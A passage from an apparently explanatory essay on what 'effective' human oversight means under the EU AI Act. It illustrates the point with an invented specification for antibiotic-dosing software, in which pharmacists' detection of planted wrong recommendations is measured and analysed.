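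The omission is defensible because the Act covers everything from job applications to power grids, and a single pass mark for all of them would be arbitrary. Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so a regulator could reasonably ask them to include the overseer in those tests. Technical standards may eventually supply some figures. Until then, each provider has to decide what "effectively" means for its product.

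Research on the Act doesn't fill the gap either. Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 58 papers and derived four principles for designing systems that comply with it. They put human oversight under a principle called "Automation Level" and stress that people need transparency and explanations to intervene. Those are plausibly necessary, but the clinicians who saw explanations of a biased model still followed much of its wrong advice.

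### A specification that includes the supervisor

A company could describe the supervisor in the same document as the machine. The example below does this for the antibiotic software, using invented figures. In it, the hospital measured error detection by slipping wrong recommendations into the pharmacists' ordinary work for two months. If a pharmacist approved one, the software cancelled it before it reached a patient. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the scans of real bags.

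| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | 5 of 10: the software recommends one dose, and nothing happens until a pharmacist approves it |
| If she doesn't respond | The order waits; after 30 minutes the software pages the duty doctor |
| Independent evidence | The weight on the ward chart, shown beside the weight in the record; the date and result of the latest kidney test |
| Time | Checking takes 3 minutes on average and up to 5; the limit of 80 recommendations per eight-hour shift allows 6 minutes each |
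| Competence | Pharmacists trained in antibiotic dosing; anyone covering for them must first pass a test with planted errors |
| Known weaknesses | Weights entered in pounds; kidney function that has changed since the last test |
| Software errors | About 1 recommendation in 200, from a full review of a random sample |
| Wrong advice rejected | 48 of 60 planted errors (80 per cent; 95 per cent interval 68 to 88) |
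| Same result by type of error | Weight in pounds, 29 of 30; outdated kidney test, 19 of 30 |
| Other advice rejected | 59 of 2,940 recommendations (2 per cent) |
| Test again when | The software, the screen, the staff or the workload changes |

The first two rows are about authority, and a level covers most of what they contain. The hospital can use the other rows to estimate how useful the pharmacists' authority is. Of 10,000 recommendations, about 50 would be wrong. If the pharmacists detected 80 per cent of these, they would stop 40 and let 10 through. They would also reject about 200 correct recommendations.

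The split by type of error is the most useful part for anyone who wants to improve the system. Pharmacists notice nearly every weight entered in pounds, presumably because the two weights are side by side on the screen. They miss more than a third of the errors caused by an outdated kidney test, because they can't tell from the date of a test what a new one would find. Requiring the software to request a new test when the old one is more than a day old would probably do more good than a general reminder to be careful.

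The 80 per cent detection rate is probably too high. The hospital planted equal numbers of the two kinds of error, and if four-fifths of the real errors came from outdated kidney tests, detection would be only 70 per cent. Planting errors also made wrong recommendations about five times as common as usual, and people tend to notice a larger share of errors when errors are more frequent. The hospital could reduce this problem by planting errors less often, but it would wait longer for an answer.

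A small hospital might be able to plant only ten errors. If its pharmacists caught eight, the rate would again be 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval would run from 49 to 94 per cent, too wide to distinguish a good check from a poor one. Hospitals with the same software could pool their results, as long as their pharmacists use the same screen and have similar training and about the same time for each patient.
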